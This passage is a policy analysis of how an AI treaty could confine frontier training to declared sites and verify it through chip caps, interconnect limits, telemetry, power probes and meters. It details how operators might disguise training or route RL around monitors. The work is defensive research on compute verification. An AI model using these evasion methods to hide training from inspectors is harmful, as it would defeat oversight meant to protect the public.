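where C is the size of the run in FLOP, n the number of chips, r the operations each chip can perform per second and u the share of that speed the run achieves. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, at 40% utilisation. Together they complete 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

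Sixteen such chips complete 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes them about five years. MIRI's researchers estimate two years because they assume 50% utilisation and faster 8-bit arithmetic. The table uses the slower assumptions and adds two other sizes of site. The largest has the equivalent of 446,000 H100s, the present capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin as estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing.

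| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 2,500 years |
| 8,000 | 4 days | 1 year | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 145 days |
| 446,000 | 1.6 hours | 6 days | 32 days |

A 16-chip limit suits MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, because an unmonitored cluster of that size would need years to reach the ceiling. The limit would make little sense in a confinement rule, which is supposed to leave large inference centres alone. An inference centre with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP overnight, too quickly for anyone to query it. Confining runs that small would require constant monitoring of every large data centre, which is what MIRI proposes.

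With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same centre would need about a month. To make the run last a year, negotiators would have to limit undeclared sites to about 8,000 chips, which would ban many of the inference centres the rule was meant to permit. The limit would also soon be outdated. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and 8,000 chips could train it in 40 days.

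Size limits alone could not keep frontier training at declared sites for long. The rule would also need to restrict how operators of large inference centres connect and use their chips.

### The register of sites

MIRI's Article V offers a model for the register. Within 120 days, each state would list the location, type, number and network links of the chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. Facilities would have to be open to inspection and might, for instance, have to be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with international flights. A state could not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors could cover. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

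A confinement rule would need a firmer limit on the number of sites. Companies can run inference at a declared site as well as train there, so they would have a strong incentive to declare all their large data centres and keep the option of training at any of them. The list would soon resemble MIRI's register, and the rule would do little to restrict where training happens. START allowed each side only five space launch facilities, and the ABM Treaty allowed one or two deployment areas. A similar limit on training sites would give inspectors fewer places to watch, but it would also account for most of the rule's costs to companies.

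The rule would have to require earlier notice of a new site than the ABM procedure did for test ranges. Thirty days was soon enough to report a new range because a range took much longer to build, but a company could start frontier training at an existing inference centre without building anything. A centre with 446,000 chips could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 32 days, so a notice sent at the thirty-day deadline would arrive when the run was almost over. The state should therefore have to provide the site's details before training starts, as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty required for a new testing area.

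Negotiators would also have to decide what happens if the other side does not answer a request for approval. Under the version of Article IV in *If Anyone Builds It*, a training run is approved if an international authority does not respond within 30 days, though the authority can extend the period. MIRI's paper requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If a confinement rule required written consent for a new site, either government could hold back its rival by refusing to reply. Treating silence as consent after a fixed period seems better suited to a rule meant to let research continue, provided the site meets published conditions.

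### How much capacity each site may hold

A cap on chips could not stop a training site from also running many copies of a model, but it could slow training and give other governments time to respond. The example run takes almost five months with 100,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin to reach the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s in the second quarter of 2028, enough to complete the run in just over three days at 40% utilisation.

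A cap low enough to matter would be far below what companies already have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI alone at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. Capping the number of chips that may work on a single run would burden companies less than capping the whole site, because the other chips could still serve users or train smaller models. Like the ABM Treaty's limit of fifteen launchers, the cap would have to apply to all declared sites together, or a company could get around it by combining several sites. Inspectors would also need enough access to see how an operator had divided its chips.

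### What may run elsewhere

The rule would let anyone run trained models, or train below the threshold, at undeclared sites. This exemption might cover most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

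The closest precedent is Article VI of the ABM Treaty, which forbade the parties to give air-defence equipment the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles. An AI clause could similarly forbid operators to equip undeclared sites for frontier training. MIRI's Article VII lists restrictions that could serve this purpose, including limits on how much data chips can exchange, how fast they can calculate and how precise their numbers are.

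Whoever writes such limits has to anticipate how people would get around them. The original MIRI draft defined a covered cluster by its computing capacity and the speed of the links between servers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that under this definition, a state could have trained a model on many small groups of chips, each below the limit. MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, equal to the memory of 16 H100s, to reduce the number of chips each group could hold. The draft already prohibited training across such groups, but the change made it more expensive and easier to detect.

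Leaving inference unrestricted is also risky if the models become dangerous. MIRI's researchers argue that controls on training are enough only if the world stops before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, an agreement would have to control inference too, which a rule that only confines training does not do.

A partial remedy would be to follow START, which allowed prototype missiles at test ranges but not at submarine bases. The rule could likewise keep a new model at its declared site until it had passed agreed tests, and only then allow unrestricted inference elsewhere. This would be stricter than simple confinement. It would depend on tests that can find dangerous abilities and on good security, because one leaked copy would defeat it.

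### Who settles doubtful cases

The parties would need a joint commission to interpret terms such as "training run" and adjust the threshold as methods improved. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need the approval of an Executive Council. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and each could veto a change.

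Disputes about compliance would be harder to settle. MIRI's draft would give a state five days to answer an inquiry. The Council could then require more monitoring, order the state to give up chips, or call for sanctions. But the draft requires consensus for the Council's own decisions, so a member accused of cheating could probably block a finding against itself. The Standing Consultative Commission had the same weakness in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

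Delay would do more damage in a dispute over training, because the developer could finish the model while the commission was still meeting. An automatic pause would help. When one state challenged a run, the operator would save the current weights and stop for perhaps ten days while inspectors visited. It could then resume with little lost work, though its chips would be idle or doing something else in the meantime. To prevent a government from using challenges to delay its rival, the agreement could limit each side to a few a year, much as START set an annual quota for encrypted test flights.

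### Training runs spread over several data centres

A rule written around individual sites would fit badly with how companies now train their largest models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, across more than one data centre. The usual method is data parallelism. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their updates to keep the copies identical.

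Companies split training across sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. *PowerScale* (2026) says that suppliers cannot provide new power as quickly as AI training requires, or in the right locations, and calls training across several sites an emerging standard practice. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) also cites permit delays and rules that prevent some training data from leaving a location. The main technical difficulty is that chips wait while updates travel between sites. Both papers propose ways to reduce this waiting. Methods that need much less communication could eventually allow companies to spread training further.

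Microsoft has built such a network between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says dedicated fibre-optic cable connects the sites because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The sites are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and Microsoft designed them to run models as well as train them. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

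A confinement rule could allow a training run to span several sites if the state had declared them all. But Microsoft's network also connects the Fairwater sites to older supercomputers and to its wider cloud. Unless all of these were declared too, links fast enough for training would connect declared and undeclared sites. In place of START's 100-kilometre rule, an AI agreement would need a limit on the data passing between declared and undeclared sites, low enough to hinder joint training but high enough to let users' questions and finished models through.

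That limit would also give companies a reason to move more computing to declared sites, where power is already scarce. Epoch AI expects the chips and other computing equipment at Fairwater Wisconsin to need about 2,300 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028, up from 369 megawatts.

### Chips that both train and serve users

Companies also move chips between training and inference as demand changes. Microsoft says it built Fairwater to handle varied work, and that its network lets it assign pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of training data to different sites as needed. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, quotes Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centre team: "Let's stop talking about training versus inference." Hoeschele said OpenAI used to stop training its models at a certain point, but now they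 are essentially always in training.

Continuous training makes a running total for each model more important, since a run may have no clear end. Confinement would still be possible. OpenAI could update a model at declared sites and regularly send new weights to inference centres, but it could no longer use spare inference chips for frontier training at night or at other times of low demand.

There appears to be no published estimate of that loss, but a rough calculation shows how large it could be. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about equally between inference and research, including training. Suppose, then, that OpenAI needs 850,000 of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for inference at the busiest times, but only three quarters of those on average. With a shared fleet, it could use the other 212,500, on average, for training. With separate fleets, it would have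 to buy that many more chips for its declared sites to do the same amount of training. At MIRI's price of about $31,000 a chip, they would cost about $6.6 billion, before buildings and electricity.

The actual cost could be much lower. Demand might vary less, or the company could fill quiet hours with experiments below the threshold and other work the rule allows anywhere. Some inference chips are also already unavailable for training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when Amazon, Google or Microsoft hosts a developer's model for its own cloud customers, the developer may be unable to reassign those chips to research. Separating that capacity from training would cost the developer little.

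### Which developers would lose most

A company with one very large campus and enough power would find confinement easiest, since it could declare the campus and train there as before. Google and Microsoft would have to reorganise their networks, but they own many sites and could choose which to declare.

Developers that rent from several providers would be in a weaker position. *Industry & Competition* (2026), a commentator's account of the AI business, says Anthropic gets computing capacity from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and a data centre called Colossus 1, where it takes the full 300 megawatts. If that is right, Anthropic would depend on other companies, some of them competitors, to offer their sites for the list. A government with only a few places on the list might also prefer sites that several developers could share, which would help firms like Anthropic but put rivals' most valuable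 model weights in the same buildings.

The rule would have little effect on small developers while they trained models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A growing company that reached this threshold would suddenly need space at a declared site, which established companies might already have filled. Developers in a country without a declared site would have to train abroad, under another government's control. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore preserve the two countries' lead, so other countries would have reason to demand their own sites or guaranteed access before joining.

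## Can training be told apart from inference at a facility?

Researchers can tell training from inference in small tests, at least when nobody disguises the training. Large-scale training moves far more data between servers than inference does, and the chips' power use follows a regular pattern that is absent during inference. In 2026 researchers detected training from network traffic, the chips' own readings and the current in a power cable. Their detectors did worse against some kinds of disguised training, and nobody appears to have published a test at a working data centre with thousands of chips.

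A confinement rule needs such measurements because a large inference centre would have enough chips for a frontier run.

### What training adds to inference

A model produces a token by passing data through its layers once, from first to last. Engineers call this a forward pass, and inference consists only of forward passes. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory.

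A training step also begins with a forward pass, over a batch of examples. The chips then compute the gradient in a backward pass, working from the last layer to the first. In a large run, different groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, and the groups average their gradients before updating the weights.

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference because of the backward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that a developer can shift this extra energy use around but cannot avoid it while the model is still learning. But this difference is hard to use on its own, because an inspector who knows only a site's energy use does not know how many tokens it processed.

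A snapshot of a chip's activity is not enough to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of work other than training on an H100 chip and measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. By this measure, processing a prompt during inference can look almost exactly like training. A detector has to track changes in a chip's activity over time or monitor the traffic between servers.

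*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge, and reinforcement learning already weakens the distinguishing signals because so much of it is inference.

### How much data the chips exchange

The clearest difference is in the network traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by a MIRI researcher, estimate it for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes for each weight, the size of the gradient is

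671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.34 terabytes.

Each copy of the model sends and receives about this much at every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic in both directions comes to about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin round to 10¹¹.

For inference, they consider a node of 72 chips, meaning a group with fast internal links that can hold a copy of the model. Each chip handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second, and a token takes up about two bytes:

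72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 × 10⁶ bytes per second.

The paper rounds this to 10⁶, so training needs about 100,000 times as much communication between nodes as inference. The gap is so large that either estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. The difference is much smaller inside a node, because chips that share one copy of a model have to exchange a lot of data during both training and inference.

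An interconnect limit would use this gap by capping traffic between nodes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit the idea to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 described a "fixed set" of chips with fast links to each other but not to other chips. At one megabyte per second, a single exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take more than 15 days instead of a few seconds, while users' questions and the model's answers would still get through.

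Such a limit suits a confinement rule better than a cap on the number of chips at a site. A centre could keep 100,000 chips for inference if it divided them into nodes of 72. If each chip ran at the speed of an H100 with 40% utilisation, one node would need about 110 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit would not prevent smaller runs, since a node could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 months, but the rule would allow those at any site.

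### The test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two servers joined by an ordinary Ethernet link, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. They trained two small language models across the servers and then ran inference for text, images and short videos.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| Low-communication training (DiLoCo) | Spikes of 0.15–0.20 gigabytes per second |
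| Generating images | Peaks near 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

Video generation used less of the link than image generation, because the chips spent longer computing between transfers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of one megabyte per second, which is more than any inference traffic they measured and far less than ordinary training uses. The operator could treat it as a hard cap or as a threshold for an alarm. They also suggest an alarm when traffic exceeds two gigabytes in an hour.

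DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a harder case because each copy of the model trains alone for many steps before the copies combine their changes. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the copies combine changes every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alarm still detected the run because the exchanges produced regular spikes 150 to 200 times the proposed limit.

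A hard cap would also have slowed the DiLoCo run, though much less than ordinary training. The ordinary run probably lasted about an hour and a half, the time needed to move its 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second. Under a cap of one megabyte per second, the same traffic would take almost four months, while DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. The delay grows with the number of weights. With 671 billion weights and ten-second steps, the copies would train for 83 minutes and then wait 15 days to combine their changes, making the run about 270 times slower.

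### Where to set the limit

The proposed limit may be too low for a busy inference service. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest starting negotiations at 1 to 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 megabytes per second), but their estimate for a 72-chip node is above that range, at 1.44 megabytes per second. In the image test, the servers received one request every two seconds. A commercial service might handle many per second and need a higher limit.

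Even a generous limit would stop ordinary training. At 100 megabytes per second, exchanging the gradients of the 671-billion-weight model would take almost four hours, while a normal step takes ten seconds. But a DiLoCo run with 500 steps between exchanges would take less than four times as long as usual, which a determined developer might accept. Negotiators would have to choose the limit with low-communication training in mind, and lower it if the methods improved. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that future methods might fit below the limit altogether.

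Operators also need an exception for loading a model onto the chips. At two bytes per weight, the 671-billion-weight model is as large as its gradient, so loading it at one megabyte per second would also take 15 days. Inspectors could allow occasional bursts, or have the operator send the weights through a server they trust so they can check the file first. Loading moves data in only one direction, which helps distinguish it from the two-way exchanges of training.

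The test was small. Production nodes can contain dozens of chips and divide models among them in more complicated ways. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not test reinforcement learning or fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of the weights. They monitored only the main network and internal links, so they would have missed traffic over any other connection. The monitor was ordinary software running on the operator's own servers, and they call it "trivially spoofable". A hardware limit on traffic would be harder to evade. In the same year, Amodo Design, which hosts instrumented chips for security research, built a prototype that uses network processors to limit each server tray's traffic.

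### Readings from the chips

AI chips already produce readings of their own activity. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of them: processor and memory utilisation, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Their software collected these once a second without measurably slowing the chips. The readings do not include model weights, training data or users' questions, so companies might accept their collection more readily than inspections of their code.

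The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200 used in data centres. Training accounted for 867 runs, and the researchers tried to disguise 421 of those. Inference accounted for 352, and the remaining 185 were mostly scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video work or idle chips.

Rahman and Tajdari then fitted a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees that vote on each stretch of data. The trees could use averages such as the mean power, and how the readings rose, fell and repeated. Given 30 seconds of telemetry, the forest was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. When they fitted it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time, so inspectors might not need examples from every new Nvidia chip.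 They did not test chips from Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei.

Over five rounds, the researchers invented ways to disguise training and then improved the detector. It caught every disguise it had been given examples of. Its performance on new disguises is a better guide to a real dispute, because a state trying to cheat would probably use one. Its average detection rate for these was 95.2%, or 92.2% including disguises that the researchers designed with full knowledge of the detector. In the hardest case, the rate was 43%.

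Disguises that used several chips were easier to detect, at 99.6% or more, which is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips. But Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one server, far fewer than a frontier run uses, and did not test traffic between servers.

### Measuring the current from outside

Inspectors could measure a chip's power supply instead of relying on the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe senses the magnetic field around the cables, so nobody has to open the chip or install software on it.

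Researchers recorded 930 five-second traces at about ten million measurements a second, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, counting an idle chip as one. A random forest classified each trace as training, inference or something else, and was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 of the measurements, so a cheaper probe might be good enough.

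Gargiulo and Kulp added 680 traces of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise. They tested the detector on each kind after fitting it to data that included only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three kinds of disguise, and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. They then added a rule to detect weight updates, during which power use dips briefly because the chip is mostly reading and writing memory. With this rule, detection of the hardest kind rose to at least 98%.

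Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule so that it caused no extra false alarms in the recordings they used for calibration, but in the same test it raised the false-alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points on recordings they had held back. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% on the models they measured. A developer who lost half the speed would need twice as many chips, or twice as long, to complete the same run.

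The inference traces covered only the processing of prompts, not the generation of answers. Generation uses a chip differently, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a busy chatbot service.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested both activities. He recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU doing the work its operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching a detector what training looks like. This method needs no examples of disguised training, which is an advantage if a state might invent new disguises. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

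The result depends on a good recording of the declared work. If the recording omits part of that work, the detector may raise alarms almost constantly, which inspectors would notice. But some incomplete recordings, and recordings that the operator has corrupted, can make the detector miss training without raising any alarms. Inspectors could test a recording by running some known training to see whether the detector responds, though Kimpson found that this does not expose every bad recording. He also used a very small model, with 168 million weights, and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. Inspectors would probably need new recordings whenever a company changed its models or serving software, which can happen often.

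### False alarms on 10,000 chips

A detector that is right 98% of the time can still overwhelm inspectors if it watches enough chips. In a centre with 10,000 chips all running permitted work, a detector with Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 306 chips in each 30-second window, or raise about 880,000 false flags a day.

Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only after several suspicious windows, and it raised just one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would still produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, because the estimate rests on a single alarm.

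Waiting longer should reduce false alarms, though probably by less than it would if false flags were independent. Suppose the detector raised an alarm only after flagging the same chip in five windows in a row. If false flags were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.0306⁵, or about 3 in 100 million, and the whole centre would have less than one false alarm a day. But a permitted job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next, and thousands of chips may be running the same job.

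Counting flagged chips across the centre is more promising, because a frontier run cannot fit on a few chips. The table shows how many chips the detector would flag in one window if some of the 10,000 were secretly training. It uses two detection rates from Rahman and Tajdari, 98.9% overall and 42.6% in their hardest case, with the same false-positive rate for both.

| Chips secretly training | Flagged at 98.9% detection | Flagged at 42.6% detection |
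|---|---|---|
| 0 | 306 | 306 |
| 100 | 402 | 346 |
| 2,000 | 2,223 | 1,097 |

With 100 chips secretly training, three out of four flags would be false even at the higher detection rate, and inspectors could not tell which chips to examine. With 2,000 chips secretly training, the total number of flags would be far above normal even if the detector missed more than half of those chips. At the speed of an H100 and 40% utilisation, 2,000 chips would need about four years to complete 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would have to use more chips, raising the total further.

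A detector that often misses disguised training on a single chip might therefore still reveal a frontier run. The calculation assumes that inspectors know how many false flags to expect, a number that would change whenever the operator introduced a new service. It also assumes that results from one or a few chips carry over to thousands. Inspectors would need a second way to settle suspicious cases, such as re-running a sample of the recorded work.

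The best setting for the detector also depends on what follows an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's forest gives a probability of training, and inspectors can choose how high it must be before they act. They can use a low threshold if an alarm only leads to a written question, but they would need much stronger evidence if it stops the operator's chips for several days, as a treaty challenge might.

### Who controls the readings

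All the results from chip telemetry depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud company checking on a customer can often trust them, because the customer does not control the underlying computer. Under a treaty, however, the company or state that runs the data centre controls the software that reports the readings, and may itself be hiding the training.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) says that current chips have no trustworthy way to record how their owners use them. Someone with full control of the computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. The secure modes on some processors do not solve the problem, because researchers have repeatedly broken them and Nvidia does not claim that its version withstands advanced physical attacks.

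Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need three protections. The monitoring software must get the readings by a path the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign the readings with a key held in its hardware, in a way that stops anyone from resending old ones. The computer must verify the monitoring software at startup, so that nobody can replace it with a version that labels everything as inference. Until chips have these protections, even a perfect detector would be useless against an operator who sent it false data.

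Missile negotiators had an easier task because each side could compare the telemetry from the other's missile flights with its own observations. An AI inspector could similarly check the power a chip reports by measuring the server's electricity use from outside. Rahman and Tajdari tried this with an ordinary smart plug on one desktop computer running 49 kinds of work. For undisguised work, the plug's readings largely agreed with the power the chip reported. The plug also picked up activity elsewhere in the computer. Some disguised runs used 180 to 230 watts beyond what the chip reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

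A current probe belongs to the inspectors and does not depend on the operator's software, but they would have to protect it from tampering and would probably need someone at the site all the time. Companies would also worry about their secrets, because a probe precise enough to detect training might reveal something about the model. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

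Monfared and colleagues propose that an inspector send a chip computational puzzles and time the answers, which requires neither trusted chips nor a probe. A chip busy with other work should answer more slowly than expected. The puzzles can show that someone is using a chip that should be idle, but not whether it is training a model or running one, so they would be of limited use at a busy inference centre.

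### What a power meter can show about a whole site

A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be much less intrusive than thousands of probes. In large-scale training, all the chips compute at the same time and then wait together while they exchange gradients, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle, often about once a second. An inference service's power use fluctuates without a steady rhythm because users' questions arrive at random.

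Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method for detecting training from its repeating power cycle, even when the cycle's speed drifts. In their simulations, power use fell by about 30% each time the chips exchanged data. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected undisguised training in at least 96% of five-minute windows. It needs at least two power readings a second, so an electricity meter that averages over several minutes would not work.

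At that rate, a site doing permitted work would cause about three false alarms a day, which inspectors could handle. Kimpson and colleagues also combined all of a day's windows into one judgement, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This method caught 87% of the runs within a day against the hardest disguise they found. In a small experiment, the same disguise forced the developer to use 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

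These results come entirely from simulated data. The researchers based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but had to design the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real facility. The method searches for cycles lasting roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it might not recognise a training run with ten-second steps, although inspectors could extend the range by analysing longer stretches of data. Other regular activity, such as processing a large batch of documents, could also trigger a false detection. Data centres may install batteries to smooth their power use for the electricity grid's benefit, and these could hide the cycle from the meter. Inspectors could then place another meter between the batteries and the chips.

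A confinement rule would also let undeclared sites do some training, and the method would detect a permitted run below 10²⁶ FLOP just as it would a forbidden one. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to know how much computation each run had used. A power meter measures this poorly because the energy per operation varies with the format of the numbers, their values and how far the chip has to move them.

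Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden computation a power record could fail to rule out. On A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do more operations per second in less precise formats. If inspectors can re-run the declared work and impose the other restrictions the researchers consider, the worst case falls to 5.9%. At a site with 100,000 chips of H100 speed, 5.9% of capacity would still be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in about 200 days.

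Satellite images can show details smaller than a metre, including a site's cooling equipment and power lines. Analysts can use these and the site's size to estimate how many chips it could support, and thermal images can indicate whether it is operating. But occasional images cannot capture a cycle that repeats every second, and they cannot show the network links between servers, which are indoors. The direction the Krasnoyarsk radar faced cast doubt on its stated purpose, but Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centres for both training and inference, so their appearance gives no comparable clue to what the chips are doing on a particular day.

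## Which AI work is neither clearly training nor clearly inference?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the most important unclear case, because most of its computation can consist of a model generating attempts at tasks, which is the same operation as answering users. Other unclear cases include attaching small sets of new weights to finished models, using models to write training data, and running experiments and evaluations. Developers may also let models keep learning while in use. Careful counting rules could settle many of these cases, but inference would still not be safe to leave unrestricted, because a model can gain ability or do harm without any change to its weights.

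### How much of an RL run is inference

In an RL step, the model first attempts tasks, and only the last part, the adjustment, changes its weights. If training were defined literally as changing the weights, a developer could produce the attempts at an undeclared site and count only the adjustments towards the threshold.

The size of this gap depends on how many attempts the developer throws away. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) applies the usual approximations to RL, 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it. If a developer generates k tokens for every token it trains on, the attempts account for

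2k ÷ (2k + 6) = k ÷ (k + 3)

of the RL computation. That is a quarter if the developer uses every attempt once, and half if it uses one in three.

Developers discard attempts because many of them teach the model nothing. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems, with 16 attempts at each problem. Their method compares the attempts at each problem, so the model learns almost nothing when all 16 succeed or all 16 fail. The system therefore kept producing attempts until it had a full batch of useful ones. In the two main experiments, the machines producing attempts did about 4.5 times as much computation as the machines updating the weights, so inference made up about 82% of the total (4.5 ÷ 5.5).

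The effect on a threshold also depends on how much RL a developer does compared with pre-training. Few public figures exist for the largest models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of computation for RL rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so their best share could be quite different.

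Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 3.5 × 10²⁵ on RL, which is 28% of the total. The table shows three ways to count the run, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| What counts | Pre-training | RL | Total | Above the threshold of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only, with 82% of RL as inference | 9.0 | 0.6 | 9.6 | No |
| Weight updates only, with every attempt used once | 9.0 | 2.6 | 11.6 | Yes |
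| Updates and all attempts | 9.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 | Yes |

The literal definition would let the developer in the first row do everything at undeclared sites. It would exclude 23% of the computation in this example, and more if RL took a larger share. A confinement rule should therefore count every attempt made for a training run, including discarded attempts.

### Attempts on scattered machines

Counting the attempts does not settle where a developer may produce them. Jaghouar and colleagues updated the weights on a trusted cluster but produced the attempts on volunteers' machines around the world. Sending each new 62-gigabyte set of weights to these machines took 14 minutes on average. The system did not have to pause for this, because the machines could use slightly old weights while the cluster prepared the next ones. In the team's tests on a smaller model, weights up to four steps old worked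 as well as current ones.

The resulting model was only slightly better than the starting model. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and it became a little worse at following instructions. The starting model had already gone through a lot of RL, so the experiment is better evidence that the method is feasible than of how much a developer could gain from it.

Companies have a commercial reason to use the same arrangement. In *ROSE*, a project by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed a day of real user traffic on eight chips and found that they used only 18.9% of their processing capacity on average. The *ROSE* system runs RL attempts in the idle time and frees the chips when users need them. In tests on up to 48 training chips and 64 chips that also served users, training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as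 fast as it did on systems with a fixed set of chips. *TensorHub* (2026) describes using spare inference chips in a second data centre as a production scenario, though its own test used only 24 chips.

Reinforcement learning (RL) could get past a limit on network traffic that would stop pre-training. The machines producing attempts receive new weights and send back text, without having to exchange gradients, so from outside they resemble an inference service that often reloads its model. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of weights stayed the same from one RL step to the next, so they sent only the changes. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports reducing the data sent per step by a factor of 79 for a model with 8 billion weights.

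If the same reduction worked for INTELLECT-2, each update would shrink from 62 gigabytes to about 0.8. At the proposed limit of one megabyte per second, it would arrive in 13 minutes, which is less than the 21 or 22 minutes the training cluster took per step. For a model with 671 billion weights, an update would take almost five hours, which would slow RL considerably but might not stop it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the large difference in traffic holds mainly for pre-training that updates all the weights, and that their mechanism may not work against RL.

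The simplest rule would require companies to produce all attempts for a run above the threshold at declared sites. RL has just given companies a good use for their idle inference chips, and this rule would take it away. Letting companies produce attempts anywhere, as long as they counted them, would keep those chips in use. But inspectors would then have to rely on the companies' own records for what could be most of the computation in an RL run.

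### Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights

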